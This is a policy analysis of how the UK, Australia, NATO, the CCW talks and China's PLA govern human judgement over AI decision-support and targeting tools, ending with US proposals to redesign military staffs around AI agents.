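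They would not help the intelligence officer when the top-ranked report contradicts a trusted patrol leader. Crilly does not discuss when to doubt an output, how long to spend checking it or when to switch a tool off. He usefully suggests that AI could challenge a staff's assumptions, but does not say how a staff should challenge the AI. His advice to experiment, get it wrong and try again is close to Heifetz's idea of adaptive work. It suits an exercise, but a mistaken strike cannot be undone, and Crilly does not say where the experimenting should stop.

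JSP 936, which Crilly does not cite, is the better source on this part of leadership. It requires organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe to raise problems with an AI system. It also calls for training on hard cases that make a team return to its older ways of working, so that users learn how far to trust the tool.

### Two years of putting the rules into practice

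By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had appointed responsible officers, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. In *Laying the Groundwork*, the Ministry of Defence described its progress as "at a formative stage". Every organisation cited a shortage of qualified people in its statement, and the work of turning the policy into guidance for particular uses was unfinished. The Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook covering a system's life cycle, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *Laying the Groundwork* is the ministry's self-assessment, and it does not include the number of systems approved, refused or withdrawn.

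JSP 936 requires documents made with the help of AI to state this clearly, unless the tool is outside its scope. But Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, found from a freedom of information request that the ministry does not centrally track this use and leaves staff to verify the AI's output. The ministry is not necessarily breaking the rule, which does not require a central register, but the lack of one makes compliance hard to check.

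The Army's Asgard programme is a harder test of the rules. Its AI identifies and ranks targets, then suggests weapons to destroy them, according to Rozouvan's *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*. The ministry awarded contracts in January 2025, two months after publishing JSP 936, and soldiers had a prototype in Estonia four months later, according to the procurement agency DE&S. A year later the ministry named 26 companies to develop more decision-support software for Asgard, Computer Weekly reported in *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Critics told Computer Weekly that faster targeting would kill more civilians, but they cannot examine Asgard's risk rating or its reviewers' error rate, which JSP 936 does not require the ministry to publish.

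In June 2026, five leaders, including the defence secretary and the head of the armed forces, signed *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a Ministry of Defence letter to all staff. It announced Taskforce RAID, which is to bring AI into intelligence, planning, electronic warfare and drone swarms. The leaders promised to add leadership in AI-enabled operations to officers' education, include AI in every major exercise, and develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework. They also asked for a cultural shift "away from scepticism", by which they may have meant reluctance to use AI at all. An intelligence officer still needs some scepticism to catch a bad ranking.

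Ministers gave the taskforce £100 million and exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls", according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. The group does not say that these exemptions extend to JSP 936. It also reports that the ministry has replaced its AI Ethics Advisory Panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The old panel had no power of approval, but its members had included critics from outside the ministry.

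### Does assurance slow adoption?

Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, wants the forces to use new AI models at least every six months. "If we don't, we'll lose," he said, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. Full testing could make that pace impossible. If requalification took three months, soldiers would have each model for only three months before the next appeared. Cooke cites a 2025 finding by the European Defence Agency that military AI needs updating too often for the full qualification process to be repeated each time.

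The ministry replies that clear rules speed adoption, because teams and suppliers know what they have to prove and can proceed with more confidence. The Alan Turing Institute also argues that effective assurance allows organisations to integrate AI rapidly. Asgard went from contract to prototype in four months, which shows that JSP 936 does not prevent fast work, but not that the assurance was thorough. Other delays may matter more. CSIS reports that contracts worth over £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years to award. According to Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*, a parliamentary report found Britain too slow on military AI and called for better digital infrastructure, data management and skills.

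The objection is therefore strongest for updates, and Cooke's quicker route for routine ones is a sensible response. Like the US rule on renewed review, it depends on an honest distinction between routine and material changes. Under Cooke's proposal, the Defence AI Centre would publish the criteria, but the programme's own technical authority would apply them.

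## Australia and NATO: whose standard applies when an ally supplies the system

The British rules work best on software that the ministry buys, because it can demand evidence from the supplier. In a coalition, an officer may have to act on the output of a system that another country built, tested and runs. Australian officers are likely to face this problem early, since they expect to fight alongside allies with far more AI. Australia's military AI policy has no clause on tools that an ally supplies.

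### What the Australian policy requires

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) sets three requirements. The first is lawfulness, which means that all use of AI must comply with Australian and international law. For weapons, this includes the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of any state adopting a new weapon. The second is a set of values-based principles, which call for individual accountability, attention to the effects on people, and AI that is explainable, reliable, secure and designed to limit unintended bias and harm. The third is proportionate controls, which are testing, training and reviews that match the risk.

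Under Australia's policy, an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, must always answer for an AI capability. When the capability moves from purchase into service, another official takes over, and the department must document the transfer. The Accountable Officer also makes sure that the system has a suitable "control model", such as a human in or on the loop, or machines working with other machines. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who manage equipment and do not approve strikes. A commander who approves a strike is accountable for that contribution. It is unclear who the Accountable Officer would be for a tool that Australia never bought.

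The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) welcomes the commitment to Article 36 reviews, which few states have made, but says the policy gives little detail on how the services will carry it out or test military AI. It compares the policy to "a statement of intent". In The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), an analyst proposes requiring systems to pause for human review at certain points and auditing high-stakes decisions made with AI. Such pauses suit a crisis that develops over hours but would help less when an officer has a minute and a half to decide.

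The policy also requires that people can trace how a system's inputs relate to its outputs. *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (The Strategist, 2026), whose author's company works on AI for electronic warfare, objects that nobody can do this for a jammer that keeps learning in the field. It argues for different rules for unarmed systems but accepts the requirement for AI that helps to kill. The distinction is sensible, whatever the author's commercial interest. But a partner's targeting tool does help to kill, so the requirement applies, and an Australian officer can trace only as much of the tool as the partner chooses to share.

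### Ninety seconds with a partner's recommendation

A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, shows what this could mean at a targeting desk. At 2.47 a.m., a partner's AI model recommends, with a confidence of 0.94, a strike on one of seven targets that a combined headquarters has been working on. The partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the Australian commander has met, spent sixteen hours building a picture of activity at the target. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the Australian legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice.

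The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own. The legal officer replies after two seconds of silence, but the author does not reveal the answer. The commander puts an improvised question to the partner's intelligence staff and then authorises the strike. It hits the right target with no more collateral damage than expected, and the commander thinks about it for six months. The author leaves open whether this happened, but claims to have "been in the room".

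An Australian officer is legally bound by Australian law and rules of engagement, whoever made the software. In practice, according to The Cove, Australian commanders in a coalition work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool, because Australia has published no doctrine on how to apply its own standard to an AI recommendation. The general law still requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions to check the target and limit the harm. The article's criticism is that nobody has worked out what these duties require of someone who did not build the model, cannot fully audit it and has ninety seconds to decide.

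### A matrix with 45 empty cells

The author proposes that the Australian Defence Department publish a matrix with a procedural standard in each cell. Its three dimensions are:

- the phase of targeting: surveillance and reconnaissance, target development, target acquisition, engagement, or assessment of effects;
- the tempo: deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive;
- the role of AI: decision support, recommendation, or recommendation with execution.

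That makes 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 cells, all intentionally left empty. A deliberate strike with days of preparation could require full independent verification, while a time-sensitive one might require a shorter check and a narrower set of permitted targets. An officer would need to remember only the few of the 45 rules that apply to the mission at hand.

The scene at 2.47 a.m. is hard to place in the matrix. The target is on a "dynamic" list, but ninety seconds sounds time-sensitive, and the two cells could require different checks. Somebody would have to settle the tempo before the recommendation arrived, or the commander would use part of the ninety seconds to choose a cell. The matrix also has no dimension for who supplied the AI, which was the commander's question. Adding "own" and "partner" would double the cells to 90. It would be simpler to add a few duties for every partner-supplied tool,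 as some of the author's draft procedures do.

### Five draft procedures

One author suggested these for units to try, and no force has adopted them as doctrine. The Cove gives no times for them, so the times below are guesses, except for the legal officer's thirty seconds, which come from the scene.

| Procedure | What it guards against | Time before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken confidence check | Approving a target without knowing where the recommendation came from | 15 seconds |
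| Bias flag | Treating a doubtful or untried source like a proven one | 5 seconds, with paperwork later |
| Second authority | One person's mistake | 20 seconds if the second officer is already listening |
| Legal officer's questions | A strike that is unlawful, or that only the partner's rules allow | 30 seconds |
| After-action trigger | Repeating an error that nobody noticed | None |

Done one after another, these checks take 70 of the 90 seconds and leave 20 for looking at the evidence. A unit could save time by having the second officer listen to the other checks, but the commander would still spend most of the 90 seconds following a procedure.

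In the spoken check, the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the provenance of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item. The commander at least hears that the model belongs to someone else, but the check does not explain what a score of 0.94 means. If the score is accurate, about 6 in 100 such recommendations are wrong. If all seven targets on the list had that score and the errors were independent, the chance that all seven were right would be 0.94⁷, or about 65 per cent. But the score may be inaccurate, or it may measure only whether an object is a truck, not who is driving it. Patriot crews learned their drills by rote, and the same could happen with this check, so a unit would have to vary the exercises to keep people listening.

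A bias flag marks a recommendation if the origin of the training data is unknown, a partner supplied the data, or the model has changed recently. The flag increases record-keeping and can trigger a later review, but it does not stop the strike. In a coalition headquarters that runs on one partner's system, every recommendation would carry the partner flag, and people would soon stop noticing it. The flag for a recent update would be more informative because it would appear only some of the time.

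The second authority could be required when estimated civilian harm exceeds a set level, or whenever a partner made the recommendation. Two officers who each catch half of the errors independently will together catch three quarters. But if both look at the same partner's screen, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second officer may add delay while catching few more. The second officer should therefore have a different source, such as a live drone feed.

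The legal officer's script has five questions, which leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. The officer asks:

1. whether the evidence shows a lawful target independently of the AI;
2. whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate;
3. where the data came from and which flags apply;
4. whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever the partner's standard;
5. what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.

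The fourth question settles whose standard applies. The first is the most valuable, and in the scene the truthful answer might have been no, because the commander had no evidence except the partner's. The article does not specify what should follow a "no", or what happens if the ninety seconds run out halfway through the script. It ends by reminding officers that they can refuse, but a written rule that an unfinished check means no strike, except in self-defence, would make refusing much easier for a junior officer dealing with an impatient ally.

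An after-action record would list the model, its confidence, the flags and the evidence that people checked. Formations would collect these records and use them to revise doctrine and identify strikes that went well by luck. The record would add no work during the ninety seconds. A unit would also have to log the recommendations its reviewers refused, and find out later which refusals were right, to learn how many errors the reviewers catch.

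The Cove article recognises that an officer can follow every step and still think badly. It cites Peter Layton, who argued in 2025 that AI favours what it can quantify and pushes the people working with it towards action. Only the fifth legal question really asks the commander to stop and think.

Two longer-term proposals would help before anyone uses the system. One is a course on AI-derived targeting for new officers and staff college students. The other is a new Article 36 review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. The author describes the Australian policy as committing to a review at acquisition, but the policy is slightly broader, because it directs personnel to take legal advice on which stages of a weapon's life need a review. However, it sets no fixed trigger for a review, and it discusses reviews only for AI "in a weapon system",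 which may exclude a partner's software that recommends targets.

### How the allies' standards differ in practice

The allies' texts all leave the amount of human involvement to the circumstances, and The Cove calls the American, British and NATO versions siblings.

| Text | Wording | Covers | Main check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Weapons with autonomous functions | Testing, and senior review of most autonomous weapons |
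| British JSP 936 | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Nearly all military AI | A written division of roles, and approval by level of risk |
| NATO's principles | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | AI that NATO and its members develop or consider deploying | Principles, with a board that helps to apply them |
| Australian policy | Human judgement and accountability are "central" | All defence AI, except at the signals intelligence agency | A named official, and Article 36 reviews for weapons |

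Like the American and British rules, the NATO and Australian texts set no minimum time for a decision and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. The article in The Cove treats Additional Protocol I as common legal ground. The United States has never ratified it, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

For an Australian commander using an ally's tool, the main difference between suppliers is what was checked before the tool arrived. An American tool that only recommends targets falls outside the senior review in DoD Directive 3000.09, so the commander cannot assume that anyone in the Pentagon has judged whether its users have enough time to disagree with it. Before deploying, an Australian unit could ask a British partner for the written division of roles that JSP 936 requires. It could ask an American partner for something similar, including the conditions under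 which the tool was tested and how many of its errors trained operators caught.

Those questions take weeks to answer, so they should be answered before the deployment. The Cove sets a similar exercise, in which readers pick one AI targeting tool that their area has or will have by 2028, name the standard their partner follows, and write down what their unit does when a recommendation arrives.

### NATO's principles and its Maven system

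NATO has the same problem inside its own headquarters because its 32 members have separate laws. NATO (2022) lists six principles of responsible use for AI: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. "Governability" broadly means that people can control a system and switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. A Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board helps members put the principles into practice, and NATO also uses the board to apply them to autonomous systems. NATO's summary of its revised July 2024 strategy lists accountability in teams of people and machines as an issue that needs attention.

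The June article in The Strategist likens these principles to the American senior review, but the comparison overstates the similarity. NATO's description of the board as a forum and a focal point does not include the power to reject a system, which the senior officials in Washington have. Members still have to turn a principle such as "reliability" into a test that a product can fail.

NATO now has a large system to apply its principles to. On 25 March 2025 its communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The AI-enabled platform connects command and control systems. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's military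 headquarters announced this on 30 June, and the Joint Warfare Centre republished the announcement on 12 August, which may be why Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) dates it to August. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026) mentions only an initial capability, but NATO's own text clearly refers to full capability.

The agency confirmed that Maven met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that runs its operations, and a security board cleared it for classified networks. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force behind Maven, said this allowed NATO to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". Neither the confirmation nor the clearance shows how well officers catch Maven's mistakes. According to Military Strategy Magazine, some 550 people used Maven at the Joint Warfare Centre. The exercise there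 would have been a good opportunity to plant known errors and count how many they caught. The centre's commander described a different test, in which his staff examined how Maven automated the exercise's script and the opposing force's responses.

NATO owns the system's data. In *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan (2026) quotes David describing the system as "NATO sovereign-owned", with NATO data on NATO servers. That should stop an ally from shutting off access to the data, but it does not settle who is responsible for decisions made with the system. A German and a Canadian officer who approve the same target from the same screen answer to different national laws. Maven already supports models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, and NATO plans to add more. An officer would therefore need to know which model produced a recommendation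 and whether anyone had tested it for that task.

David told Forces News that generals and admirals understand the need for AI, but that a "frozen middle" of officers at his own level resists the system and would rather keep using PowerPoint. Some of this resistance is surely habit. But colonels and majors also do much of the checking in a headquarters, and a commander who wants to win them over should find out whether they dislike the software or have seen it make mistakes.

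### The argument in Geneva

States have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts works from a draft called the rolling text. The working paper *CCW MSP 2025 WP.11* (2025) explains the draft's "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others.

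In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft. The Cove describes them as advocating meaningful human control, which is slightly imprecise. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), the delegates were debating the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control". This compromise combines "judgment" from the American standard with "control" from the campaigners' standard, and it lets the requirement vary with the circumstances.

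France, Germany and 14 other NATO members, half the alliance, signed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). The campaign group Article 36 counts two fewer in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The United States, Britain and Australia did not sign. A NATO headquarters can therefore have officers from signatory and non-signatory states working on the same system.

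Critics usually object that meaningful human control is vague, and unworkable when attacks are fast or links are jammed. Australia has another reason to hesitate, because it belongs to AUKUS, a security partnership with Britain and the United States, and has co-sponsored papers in Geneva with both. The writer in The Cove takes meaningful human control seriously as a legal proposal but does not want Australia to adopt it as a separate standard, because Australian forces have to work with those partners.

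In the 2.47 a.m. scene, the commander can refuse the strike, and so has influence over it, but barely understands how the model reached its recommendation. A strict reading of meaningful human control would probably rule out approval without independent evidence. The American wording would probably allow it if people had exercised enough judgement when they chose and tested the tool. Australia could still require independent evidence in its own rules of engagement, whatever it signs in Geneva. But its officers would then turn down some strikes that their allies would carry out, and those allies might stop offering Australia such strikes.

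Support for negotiations had grown to 76 states by September 2026, including 70 parties to the convention, more than half of its membership, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The experts' final report affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, although Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states on 18 November to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

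The convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. On 21 November, the parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference president explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Campaigners called the result watered down because it commits no one to binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The decision gives the drafters a task and a deadline, but any of the 128 parties could still block the text in 2028.

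Even a strong text might not cover the tool a commander gets from a partner. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. That description covers a drone that hunts for tanks by itself, but not the partner's tool, because a person approves each strike, even if that person has ninety seconds to decide and has never seen the evidence.

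## China's approach to AI in command

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI for many of the same tasks as Western forces, but it differs from them on who may make decisions. The PLA is the armed force of the Communist Party, whose leaders demand loyalty from commanders and have complained for a decade that some command badly. AI advice could help weak officers, but it could also shift influence over decisions to software that the Party finds hard to supervise.

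### What "intelligentized" warfare means

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of more than 100 Chinese articles, describes three stages of modernization. Mechanization gives the forces modern weapons, and informatization connects the weapons and collects their data. "Intelligentization" then uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Xi Jinping set out this sequence in 2020. He leads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, most Chinese writers describe intelligentization without explicitly defining it, so the term can cover anything from a smart warehouse to a machine that plans a campaign.

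In January 2025, two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described an "order-dispatch" model. Headquarters issues a live list of targets instead of assigning them to units beforehand. Software then compares the available weapons, estimates the damage each would do and assigns the strikes, much as a ride-hailing app matches passengers with drivers. People would then mainly judge which targets to list. But the harm to civilians depends partly on the weapon, so a person who lists a bridge has not yet judged whether the strike the software orders is acceptable.

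### Who plans and who executes

On 31 December 2024, *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, published an article on dividing judgement between humans and AI. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the article favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes" and a structure in which machines analyse data and suggest actions while commanders make the final decisions. It argued that AI lacks originality and cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them.

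If humans plan and AI executes, software could send a brigade's reserve forward by itself once the commander had approved the plan. If AI only suggests, the commander still has to order the reserve forward.

Other Chinese writers expect machines to do more. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Some predicted three phases. AI would first improve human decisions, for instance by finding similar wars in history, then write whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and finally dominate decisions on the battlefield. One argument for the last phase was that language models already outscored most people in difficult exams, so they might surpass most commanders too. But commanders, unlike people taking exams, face an enemy who may plant false evidence, and other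 *PLA Daily* writers raised this problem. Some of them concluded that humans would remain in charge for the foreseeable future.

In *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, written for Chinese naval personnel, Zhang (2024) predicts networks of weapons with little or no central direction, which would "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". He also insists that people will still determine the outcome of wars.

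China's official position that human commanders have the final say over AI-enabled operations has been steady. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, found that the number of *PLA Daily* articles explicitly stating this position rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that rise reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, because articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of these articles that stated the position grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim's keyword searches measure how often the newspaper repeats the position, not whether officers believe it.

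### A machine commander in the laboratory

Chinese researchers have given AI the most authority in war games. The National University of Defence Technology built a war-gaming system called War Skull. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) cites the university's own headline praising the second version's progress from "waiting on instructions" to "taking the initiative". Defense One (2025) reports that this version, launched in 2020, adapts its strategy to different opponents, but that its value in real combat is uncertain.

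In May 2024, a team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing described an AI commander at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander in a PLA laboratory* reports that it holds supreme command in large computer war games involving all branches of the PLA. NTD's *US Grapples With AI Policy as China Threat Looms* explains that the system lets large exercises go ahead when senior officers are busy elsewhere. The team modelled the system on human commanders, including their experience, personalities and flaws, and made it forgetful.

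The US Army's COA-GPT drafts options for human planners, whereas this system makes its own choices. Its design is still better suited to standing in for a human general than to replacing one. It copies a general's flaws, so it will not do much to correct them, but a staff could use it to learn how such a general might behave. It also learns from its games and may eventually outplay the officers it imitates, but only under the rules that programmers wrote for the game. The team confined it to the laboratory. Under the principle that "the Party commands the gun", only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA.

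Later projects have been closer to practical aids. According to Defense One, a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University developed Aiwu LLM+, which uses language models to help plan tasks within command systems. CW Pakistan describes a language-model system for battalion command as deployed, but its description is weak evidence that any serving battalion uses the system.

In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defence Technology were testing swarms in which one operator could control more than 200 drones. If each of 200 drones needed one human decision an hour, the operator would have 18 seconds per decision. The drones in such a swarm must make most choices themselves or spend much of their time waiting for the operator.

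### Officers the army does not trust

In 2015, Chinese military leaders, including Xi, began to criticise what they called the "five incapables". They said some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Kania reports that the PLA responded with more realistic training against opposing forces. She thinks outsiders should not dismiss its progress, although Chinese commentators still call the problem unresolved.

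Mission command requires these same five abilities, so an army that doubts its officers have them has good reason to control them closely and to want machine advice. Software can sort reports and compare routes, which would help an officer judge a situation and deploy troops. But an officer who cannot work out what superiors want will also struggle to recognise when a machine's plan fails to serve their purpose.

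Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) conclude that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Their study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *China's Military AI Wish List*, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Some requests were for software to predict political events or help commanders plan a response. Another was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

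Chinese writers also discuss training people to use such tools. Wang and colleagues found proposals for a standard AI curriculum, a library of teaching cases, and temporary postings to civilian construction projects that use AI. One instructor at an army college wrote that users must understand a model's limits and establish who is accountable, because the model cannot take responsibility. Other writers warned of "information cocoons", in which officers overlook anything the software does not show them. Talbert raises a very similar concern about the targeting screen.

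### Why the Party hesitates to delegate

Mission command requires subordinates to take initiative, which could look like disloyalty in the PLA. Wirth writes in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (2025) that the demand for loyalty to the Party dominates China's defence policy and pervades the PLA's culture.

However, Kania describes a PLA attempt to combine unified command at the top with "subjective initiative" for commanders at the front. AI could support either aim, by giving junior officers better information for their decisions or by letting a distant headquarters make those decisions instead. The Washington think tank CSBA reports that Chinese theorists hope cooperation between humans and machines will greatly improve the PLA's centralised decision-making. Inside Telecom's *Chinese Intelligentized Warfare Grows Stronger* quotes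 a harsher US Army report, which claims that Chinese leaders worry about corruption and want machine guidance to replace individual soldiers' decisions wherever possible. This is an opponent's assessment of Chinese motives, and Chinese military writing does not put it that way.

Central control also depends on communications. The PLA has invested in backup systems, including buried fibre-optic cables and satellites, but cables cannot reach a drone over the Taiwan Strait. Wang and colleagues infer from the many journal articles on the subject that links between unmanned systems remain a significant problem. If an enemy jams these links, a local officer will have to take over, and that officer would have had little practice if the PLA had come to rely on central direction.

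### Political officers and shared decisions

A PLA commander normally shares leadership of the unit with a political commissar of equal rank. Both belong to the unit's Party committee, which makes major decisions collectively. The formula that "the commander decides" therefore omits the roles of the commissar and the committee. In an emergency, the commander can act first and report to the committee afterwards.

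A fast decision aid is hard to reconcile with this system. If software produces a plan in seconds and the committee takes an hour to discuss it, the PLA loses most of the speed it wanted. If commanders instead treat every AI-assisted decision as an emergency, the committee learns of decisions only after they are made. One solution would be for the committee to agree on limits before an operation and let the commander work within them.

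A committee could also catch errors that a lone commander would miss, but only if its members have different information and can contradict its most senior member without expecting trouble.

The commissar's job also raises the question of whether the software itself is politically reliable. Chinese civilian authorities regulate the political content of AI output, but Wang and colleagues found no PLA article devoted to politically reliable AI. They suggest that the PLA may assume its systems comply. A planning aid could follow every rule about political language and still give advice that no Party committee would approve, such as abandoning a symbolic island to save a fleet.

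### Purges and the data that machines receive

The Party distrusts even the PLA's most senior officers. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who headed its Joint Staff Department. According to Lim, they were the last two men at that level with substantial operational experience. By August, Xi and a career discipline inspector were the only members of the seven-seat commission.

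Lim argues that the purges could damage the AI meant to make up for weak commanders. Suppose a brigade has 100 vehicles and 60 work, but its frightened commander reports 90. Planning software that uses the reported figure will assign the brigade a task that needs 90 vehicles. An experienced general might know this commander and discount the figure. Software could be trained to do the same only with accurate results, and exercises may not supply them, since new military regulations in late 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Combat would be a stricter test, but FPRI (2025) describes the PLA as lacking combat experience and using AI to make up for it.

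The argument applies mainly to software that relies on human reports, such as readiness reports. A program that recognises ships in satellite images does not need them. Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles that connected AI with data or data quality, but none that linked the purges to false data for military AI. The newspaper could hardly blame its own chairman's campaign for false data, so the lack of such articles does not show that officers have missed the problem.

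Lim also doubts that AI will replace weak commanders, because *PLA Daily* consistently rejects the idea. This argument is less convincing, because a commander can formally keep the final say while approving whatever the software recommends. The procurement requests are compatible with that outcome.

### How much outsiders can confirm

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
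| Newspapers and journals | The PLA's approved ideas and its research interests | Whether units follow them |
| Procurement requests | Demand for decision aids, target recognition and control of many drones | Whether suppliers delivered anything that works |
| War games and demonstrations | AI commanders in simulations, swarms in tests | Performance against a real enemy |
| Reports from units | AI in warehouses, education and simulated training | Use in combat decisions |

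Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up combat decisions, with no concrete applications or published results. Their review ended in July 2025, before the television report on swarms, and they could read only abstracts from some journals. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied mostly had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests prototypes. Those documents are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check them. Classified programmes could be well ahead of the published research, or much of that research could produce nothing usable.

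According to Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, the National Defence University textbook *Science of Military Strategy* (2020) presents intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. An automated translation engine produced the English version in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, and the institute warns readers to expect errors. Such errors matter when an argument depends on whether a Chinese author wrote that a machine "assists" or "decides".

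The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military described work on human-machine cooperation and a goal of "algorithmic" warfare by 2030, according to The Star. That goal does not show what a Chinese brigade can do now. The report also listed continuing problems with commanders' proficiency, according to Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

### China's public position on human control

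On 11 March 2026, the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, called for "human primacy" in military AI and for human control of all relevant weapon systems. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that he was answering a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. He objected to algorithms that make life-and-death decisions and to AI that has too much influence on decisions in war. The second objection goes further than the US directive on autonomous weapons because it would cover software that only advises. But Jiang did not say which weapons are "relevant", how much influence is too much, or how anyone could check China's own systems.

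Analysts read such statements cautiously. Kania finds that the PLA has been more pragmatic than Western forces, seeking whatever combination of human and machine gives an advantage rather than treating traditional human control as an absolute requirement. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted a rise in PLA commentary on American wartime AI, and Jiang's remarks were plainly also a criticism of a rival.

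Researchers disagree on how seriously the PLA takes the dangers of military AI. Takagi found that *PLA Daily* extensively discussed weapons that escape control, unintended first strikes and escalation. Wang and colleagues at RAND found little about uncontrolled AI or escalation. The difference may come from their sources. Takagi read the newspaper's theory pages from 2023, while the RAND team relied heavily on technical journals from 2024 and 2025, where engineers writing about topics such as tracking ships have little reason to discuss how wars start.

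China's most specific commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use them. The agreement does not mention software that might warn either country's leader that an attack had begun.

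## Redesigning the staff and training its leaders in the United States

Chinese leaders hope AI will make up for weak commanders, while American reformers mostly blame the staff system around the commander. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study, proposes replacing that system with small teams that direct AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Since then, the Pentagon has given most of its workforce access to AI tools but has reported far less training in judging the tools' output.

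### The staff system and the case against it

Reforms based on the ideas of the French officer Paul Thiébault gave Napoleon a general staff, and in the nineteenth century the Prussians made it a permanent institution. American and NATO headquarters use staffs descended from this model, with sections divided by function: 1 handles personnel, 2 intelligence, 3 operations, 4 logistics, 5 future plans and 6 communications, and three more cover training, budgets and civil affairs.

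Work in a military staff tends to pass from one section to the next. Intelligence officers describe the enemy, operations officers plan around that description, and logisticians learn what they have to deliver. As armies took on aircraft, satellites and cyber operations, they added people to coordinate the sections. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that these large staffs now also try to control how plans are carried out, which mission command leaves to subordinates.

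Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, Jensen cites Russian headquarters in Ukraine that stayed in one place and so were vulnerable to artillery, missiles and drones. He also shows a satellite image of a US brigade training in California, in which the command posts' radio emissions appear as bright red patches.

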